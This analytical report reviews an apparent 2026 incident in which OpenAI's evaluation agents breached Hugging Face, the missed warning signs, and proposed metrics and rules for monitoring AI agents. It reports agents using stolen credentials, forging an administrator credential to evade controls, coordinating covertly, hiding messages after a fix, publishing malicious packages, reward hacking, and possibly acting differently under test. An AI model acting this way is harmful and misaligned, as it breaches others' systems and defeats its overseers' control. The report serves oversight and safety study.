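Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems led staff back to the ExploitGym agents. The next day, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

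The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, on OpenAI itself. Without that attack, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, whose investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But it hadn't been running that software on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents' reasoning was often blunt, but as with Knight Capital's emails, nobody was reading it. One agent that declined to join in called what it saw "clearly infrastructure hacking".

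OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The company revised those monitors after studying this incident and gives no false alarm rate, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would perform in the next incident. A day's warning would have been enough if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. But it would have made no difference if the person paged had made the same decision as the on-call staff did on 27 June.

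### Rewards for breaking out

The training records contained an earlier signal. OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Sometimes a model earned a high score by going outside the limits of the task. For example, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward.

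OpenAI's later review covered a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents probed off-limits systems more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed this rise.

These trends suggested a cause that rebuilding a server couldn't fix. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were within reach, so when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July with a cleaned-up package store, the model had already practised misusing the old one. OpenAI thinks the rewards may have contributed to the agents' later behaviour. That is plausible, but a proper test would compare the model with a similar one trained without such rewards.

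OpenAI found the trends only when it searched its records after the incident. The signal was available in June, but nobody checked for it, just as nobody had checked BP's available data on tower start-ups.

Another signal came from the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

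(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

The comparison group is available here, which is rare, although the figure concerns messages rather than break-ins. OpenAI could have acted on the warning with little effort by removing the 198 tasks or letting agents give up on them. A correct answer to any of these tasks would also have been worth investigating, since it would have meant either a breakthrough or cheating.

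### OpenAI's words on hindsight

The technical report says that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have" instead of "could have", accepting that an earlier response would have been right, not merely possible. "Should have" is fairer for 27 June, because staff had already confirmed that the agents were doing something unauthorised.

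It is more reasonable to argue that the weaker signals were clear only in hindsight. The earliest trace OpenAI found is a file that an agent wrote to the package store on 20 April, 82 days before the break-in, and a stray file would not be a good reason to stop research. Judging the signals in between would require knowing how often staff received alerts like the one on 27 June, and how often forbidden internet access led to nothing. OpenAI has reviewed millions of its models' runs since the incident, so it can probably count those cases of access.

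Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

The technical report answered many, but not all, of their questions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and the real messages between agents that OpenAI had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

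OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, Forlini reports, and they spent six days on the review, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The review therefore excluded the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the alert on 5 July. The public account of those events comes from OpenAI alone, and it doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

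### Signs that outsiders found

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing for ways in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

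OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event. The report describes an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file, which sounds much milder. In either account, the agents were already using other people's credentials on the site they would attack in July, so this signal matches the break-in more closely than any other in the table.

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the activity in May was part of the July attack. It may still have been a precursor, if both began with agents that were stuck on a task and would try any route to finish it. Wiedermann-Moeller believes catching the May activity could have prevented the later attack. That would have been possible only if OpenAI had taken the activity more seriously than it took the message board.

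*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing, but it doesn't report any earlier signs in those cases. The best-documented case besides Hugging Face, at RubyGems, also involved OpenAI's agents. RubyGems is a site that distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language.

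The first package from an OpenAI agent appeared on RubyGems on 5 May, and more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. The agents published five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June. Security firms noticed and named the episode but couldn't tell what it was for. Many of the packages fetched public information, such as meeting calendars, from British councils' websites.

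OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only in September, and described their tasks as benign. According to two people cited by Claims Journal, its employees didn't realise the agents were responsible until outside researchers told them. The people who saw the signal couldn't interpret it, and OpenAI, which could have, didn't know about it.

San Francisco's firefighters knew which company to call because its name was on the car. RubyGems had only a weak clue about whom to contact, which was that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names.

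## What to measure in deployed AI agents

OpenAI's computers recorded its agents' misconduct for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody counted it. The earlier cases suggest four things that a company running AI agents could count. In the table, a run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish.

| Measure | What to count | Exposure | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
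| User interruptions | Times a person stops the agent mid-task, with the reason | Hours of agent work | Count only "important" interruptions |
| Blocked actions | Runs in which a control stops the agent from exceeding its permissions | Runs, by type of task | Widen the agent's permissions |
| Recurrence after a fix | Returns of a failure that the company said it had corrected | Runs in which the failure could have happened | Define the failure so narrowly that its return counts as new |
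| Outsiders' reports | Confirmed complaints from people affected by an agent they don't use | Runs with access to outside systems | Make the agent hard to identify |

### User interruptions

Interruptions of an AI agent are the counterpart of disengagements in a self-driving car. The evidence that they warn of accidents is weak, since nobody has shown that disengagement counts predicted crashes. But Uber's intervention rate did show how much its cars depended on their operators.

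Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Newer users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

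Anthropic plausibly explains this by saying that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. But people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so experienced users and beginners may have differed from the start. The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per hour. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. If experienced users' turns are twice as long as beginners', experienced users interrupt slightly less per hour, even though they interrupt more per turn.

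Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better performance is the obvious explanation for the fall, but greater trust or inattention could produce the same figures. In this invented example, interruptions halve for three different reasons:

| Per 1,000 runs | Errors | Errors users catch | Needless interruptions | All interruptions | Errors missed |
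|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Better performance | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| More trust | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Inattention | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The second and last rows have the same number of interruptions, but users miss three times as many errors in the last. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check a sample of finished runs or plant errors and see who notices.

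*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers each received a planted permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused it. People may be more careful with their own computers than in a paid study, but this is still strong evidence of inattention.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people accept 93% of permission requests in ordinary use. If users refuse 7% of harmless requests and 13.6% of dangerous ones, they are only about twice as likely to refuse a dangerous request as a harmless one, and an approval is almost no evidence that an action is safe. This is a rough estimate because the 7% and 13.6% figures come from different groups.

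Having agents ask for human approval less often might help. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). An agent that asked for approval only before those would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. But Anthropic's model classified each action in isolation, and some reversible mistakes still do a lot of damage.

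Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A company that counted only safety interruptions would face the same argument over definitions that Apple faced over disengagements, so it should publish the total along with the reasons.

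Developers should count an agent's pauses for clarification separately from user interruptions. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A developer could reduce these pauses by training the agent to guess instead, which would make it look more capable but might make it more dangerous.

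### Blocked actions

A blocked action is a near miss if it would have caused harm without the control that blocked it. The evidence for counting near misses is moderate. They weakly predicted deaths in American mines. At OpenAI, the rebuilt package store blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses two days before agents got online again.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to check risky actions before they run. Anthropic gives examples of actions this model should block, adapted from an internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Another retried a failed software release with the safety check switched off. The first example resembles what OpenAI's agents did in May, when they used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face.

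In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 200, far higher than that of a user's refusal. Yet if 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a million actions would produce 83 correct blocks and about 4,000 mistaken ones. About 98% of the blocked actions would be harmless, so the total would mostly depend on how often the check blocks harmless actions. Someone has to review a sample of the blocks before counting them as near misses.

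The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on 52 dangerous actions, which gives a plausible range of about 9% to 30%. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

Giving an agent broader permissions reduces the number of blocked actions but increases the danger, so a company should report what its agents are allowed to do alongside how often it blocked them. Anthropic limits this problem by cancelling some broad permissions, such as unrestricted use of the command line, when a user turns on auto mode. Companies should also count each kind of blocked action separately, because the research on shared causes suggests that an attempt to use someone else's password may warn of a break-in, while an attempt to delete the wrong file probably doesn't.

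### Recurrence and outsiders' reports

A problem that recurs after a fix has the strongest support as a reason to act. The tank gauge at Buncefield kept sticking after repairs, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update. These cases can't show how often a recurrence leads to an accident, but every recurrence is worth investigating because it means the fix didn't solve the problem.

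The number of repeat failures depends on what counts as "the same failure." OpenAI's agents first left each other messages in files. After the July repair, they put messages in folder names instead. Under a narrow definition, this was a new failure, but the agents were still communicating through the package store, which was what mattered. A company should therefore define a failure by its result and write the definition down before announcing the fix.

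Outsiders' reports are a well-supported way to find trouble that the operator has missed. Austin's school district, RubyGems and the exchange that received Citigroup's duplicate orders all had evidence that the operator lacked or hadn't noticed. The reports are weaker as forecasts, since San Francisco's complaints about Cruise didn't point to the dragging of a pedestrian. For AI agents, a company should also measure how long it takes to trace a report to the agent responsible, which took about four months in the RubyGems case. Agents could include a contact address in their web requests, much as a robotaxi displays its company's name.

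Counts of known incidents exist, but without the data needed to calculate rates. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs the companies searched and how thoroughly. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including whether the planned fix addresses the cause.

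### The cost of false alarms

If a company's agents complete one million runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff will have 1,000 false alarms to review each day. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours a day, which would occupy about 29 people working 40-hour weeks.

Suppose that ten of the million runs are dangerous and the monitor catches eight. Reviewers would find one real problem in every 126 alerts, or about one for every 21 hours of reading. They would probably start clicking through the alerts, as Citigroup's traders did.

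A false-alarm rate per action leads to many more reviews than the same rate per run. Anthropic's false-alarm rate is 0.4% per action, so about 18% of runs with 50 checked actions would contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A million such runs a day would need about 180,000 reviews, or 30,000 staff hours at 10 minutes per review. Anthropic avoids these reviews by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task.

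OpenAI's experience suggests that much lower rates are possible. Its monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, which would cut the 167 hours to 17.

A low alert rate is reassuring only if the monitor misses little. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. If employees had reported ten, for instance, the monitor could have flagged them all and still miss a quarter of such cases in general. No coding run triggered the highest alert level, but that result doesn't cover the hacking evaluations, which OpenAI wasn't monitoring this way. A company should publish what share of its agents' work the monitor covers.

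Ranking alerts by severity saves most of the review time. If staff read the 50 most serious of the 1,000 alerts immediately and a random tenth of the rest, review takes about 24 staff hours a day instead of 167. The random tenth helps check whether the ranking misses serious cases. If it contains one, there are probably about ten among all the low-ranked alerts.

Staff should also read some runs that the monitor didn't flag. If they read 100 a day for a month and found no problems, the rate of bad runs would probably be at most one in 1,000. This can find common faults, but it has less than a 1% chance of including any of the dangerous runs that the monitor misses in this example (two a day). Planted tests are better for finding rare failures, provided they resemble the real ones.

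### Stop rules and response times

In auto mode, the agent stops and asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is available, the program ends. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks, so the 20-block limit should seldom interrupt harmless work. Three mistaken blocks in a row will be more common than if the errors were independent, because an agent that retries a harmless action may be wrongly blocked again for the same reason.

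Stopping one run disrupts little, so a company can do it on weak evidence. Halting every run of an evaluation is more disruptive, and withdrawing a model that customers rely on is far more disruptive still. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of work, which would give staff options between ending one run and shutting everything down.

Under the process OpenAI described in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause if the alert had been rated that severe. OpenAI is still defining its severity levels, and its list of behaviours to cover includes unauthorised coordination between agents.

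OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous run could continue for an hour. An hour is short enough to interrupt a three-day attack, but on 11 July the agents took 29 minutes to go from uploading a malicious file to sharing Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

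The monitoring must now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra class, it must cover all tool use. OpenAI is also adding decoys and automatic probes to test whether its controls work, much as a nightly dummy order would have tested Citigroup's controls.

These are substantial commitments, but outsiders can't yet judge how well they work. OpenAI could publish how often staff meet the deadlines and how many alerts turn out to be false alarms. Staff could meet a 30-minute deadline by dismissing alerts too readily, so someone else should recheck a sample of the dismissals.

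### What companies have to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover serious harm. The main American example is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

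| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Much the same | Serious cyber breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure; deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
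| Near misses | Not a category | Not a category | Only as background to a serious incident |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

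The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so the most plausible ground for reporting it in California would be that OpenAI's agents deceived their developer. They had forged an administrator's credential to get past OpenAI's controls. It's debatable whether this qualifies, because the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce it.

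The EU code is clearer, giving developers five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning that their model was involved, so a similar break-in would probably be reportable. Developers may comply with the Act without following the code, and the European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

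Probably none of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the message board that one of its teams saw in May. Requiring a report for every blocked action would send regulators too many false alarms, but regulators could ask for totals of the four measures, together with exposure. California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and developers could send the totals with those summaries. New York's new AI office can write rules for additional reporting.

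Members of the public can report incidents in both California and New York, which could help people in RubyGems' position. But they have to explain on the form why the incident qualifies, and someone who sees only a flood of odd packages may not know. Both states keep the reports out of public records, according to the California act and IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. The states will release yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. If those summaries leave out exposure, researchers won't be able to calculate incident rates from them.

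### How far the comparison with cars and plants holds

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a long record without serious errors is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By the rule of three, a million runs without a serious error put the upper limit on the error rate at about three per million. But if those runs consist of 1,000 tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with nearly the same result, they are closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is about three per thousand. Cars in a fleet share software too, but OpenAI's agents could also learn from one another through their message board.

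A monitor can have the same weaknesses as the agent it watches. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 runs and its monitor misses one error in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous error goes unnoticed in one run in 100,000. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misjudges the same situations, that could rise to as many as one run in 1,000. Staff reports and checks by a different model are valuable partly because they are likely to fail in different situations from the agent.

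Unlike a refinery valve, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so evidence from ordinary use deserves more weight than a good test score.

In other respects, agents are easier to study than cars or industrial plants. A company can log every command an agent gives, while Uber's cameras could show only where an operator was looking. The company can also run a new monitor over last year's logs and count how often the signal appeared before harm and how often no harm followed. That would fill the "No accident" column of the four-cell table, which investigators of most earlier accidents couldn't do. A company whose agents run a million times a day can collect more trials in a week than a factory could in decades, although each new version of the model may behave differently.

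The logs have gaps, however. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. It also can't see whether a person checks the work afterwards, or whether a trade that an agent ordered went through. Customers can see these things, so they would have to keep some of the counts themselves.
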